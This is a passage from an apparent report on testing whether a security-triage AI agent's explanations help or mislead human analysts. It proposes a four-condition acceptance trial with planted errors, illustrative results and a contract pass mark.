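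The evidence for showing uncertainty is mixed. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people relied on the AI more when it displayed high confidence, and they found the decision less demanding. That is useful if confident outputs are nearly always right. But Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability without making their decisions more accurate, because a score can't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones that have the same score. A skilled intruder will try to look normal, so some of the agent's worst mistakes may be dismissals it made with high confidence. A warning that the agent has never seen this type of device before would be more useful to the analyst than a score of 0.97.

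Linking to evidence that people can check has the best support of these remedies. Highlighting worked in the hard mazes and in the factory because it showed people where a mistake would be visible. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which language-model explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The university SOC's analysts began using their agent seriously once it attached screenshots. None of these studies tested whether linked log records help analysts catch a wrong verdict. Citations can also make a bad explanation more persuasive if nobody opens them, so the log record should appear on the screen without a click.

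Giving reasons for and against an AI's answer is promising but unproven. The confidence interval is wide, and the reasons against can be weak when the answer is correct. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against consisted mostly of mistakes that somebody could have made. The equivalent for an alert would be "the rota may be out of date", which is true every night, so analysts would soon stop reading it. System A should give a reason against its verdict only if it can cite a record, such as a second login from another city ten minutes later.

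### An acceptance trial for System A

The company can't settle its own case from these studies, so it needs to run a trial before accepting System A's explanations. Requirement A3 sets limits on missed attacks and on time, but doesn't ask whether the AI's verdict was right. The trial should, and it needs four conditions:

| Condition | What the analyst sees besides the event and the usual tools |
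|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Verdict only | "Harmless" or "attack" |
| Verdict with explanation | The verdict and the agent's note, with its links |
| Verdict with raw evidence | The verdict and the log records the agent found, without commentary |

Comparing the second condition with the first measures what the verdict adds. Comparing the third with the second isolates the effect of the explanation, which Microsoft's phishing trial could not do. The fourth condition tests whether the note is useful. If analysts do as well with the records alone, the company can remove the text from the triage screen, so that intruders can no longer use it to influence analysts.

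The trial should use on-duty analysts working through their normal queue, because a volunteer with one task and no interruptions may check far more than a tired analyst at 4 a.m. Suppose the company has 24 analysts who each work 16 shifts a month. Each analyst spends one month in each condition, in random order. Haag excluded studies in which the same people tried several conditions, because what they learn in one affects the next. With only 24 analysts, the company has little choice but to use this design, but it should balance the orders and also analyze the first month separately.

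Once per shift, the trial plants an error by adding a staged attack that the agent has called harmless. Ideally, these are attacks from past exercises that the agent really did dismiss, along with the notes it wrote at the time. Using real errors avoids biasing the result in either direction. In the phishing trial, the planted explanations gave no sign that they were wrong, while in the mazes a mistake was always visible.

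The errors also have to be rare, because an AI that is wrong half the time, as in the car and exam studies, would make any analyst suspicious. The trial also needs some harmless events that the agent has called attacks, and plenty of correct verdicts on both attacks and harmless events.

To keep the trial safe, the company must never attach a false verdict to a real alert. A supervisor who knows which cases are staged should step in as soon as the analyst records a decision, before anyone suspends an account or sends out a crew. While an analyst is working without the AI, urgent real alerts should still reach a colleague who has the full system. Analysts should know that the trial is running and that their managers will not use individual results against them.

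**Scoring.** Each condition produces 24 × 16 = 384 judgements of a wrong "harmless" verdict. Suppose these are the results for all the verdicts of "harmless":

| Condition | Analysts agreed when the verdict was right | Analysts agreed when it was wrong | Minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer reached alone) | 80% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Verdict only | 88% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Verdict with explanation | 93% | 48% | 2.6 |
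| Verdict with raw evidence | 90% | 28% | 3.4 |

On a normal day, with 880 correct dismissals and 20 wrong ones, analysts would be correct on 92.1% of these alerts with explanations, 89.6% with raw evidence and 87.4% with only the verdict. Judged by overall accuracy alone, explanations would therefore look best. But analysts who saw them would let through nearly 10 of the 20 wrongly dismissed attacks, compared with between five and six for those who saw the raw evidence.

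Checking all 900 dismissals with raw evidence would take analysts about 12 more hours a day than checking them with explanations. It would catch four more attacks, or one for every three extra hours. The company can decide from these figures whether the extra time is worthwhile, which it could not do from an accuracy score.

The contract should fix the pass mark before the trial starts:

> **A11.** Showing analysts System A's explanations with its verdicts, rather than the verdicts alone, shall not raise the share of wrong verdicts they accept by more than five percentage points, or lower the share of right verdicts they accept by more than five. The whole 95% confidence interval for each change must lie within its limit.

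In the example, explanations raise acceptance of wrong "harmless" verdicts by eight points. If the judgements were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 1 to 15 points, so the explanations fail the test. Raw evidence lowers acceptance by 12 points, with an interval of about 5 to 19, so it would pass this part of the test. The true intervals may be wider because each analyst contributes many judgements, or narrower because each analyst also serves as their own comparison. A statistician should allow for both effects and use a short pilot to set the length of the trial.

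Given these results, the company could put the log records on the triage screen and move the agent's note to the page where analysts write their reports. Analysts would then read the note after deciding whether to close the alert, so it could still save them typing without influencing that decision.
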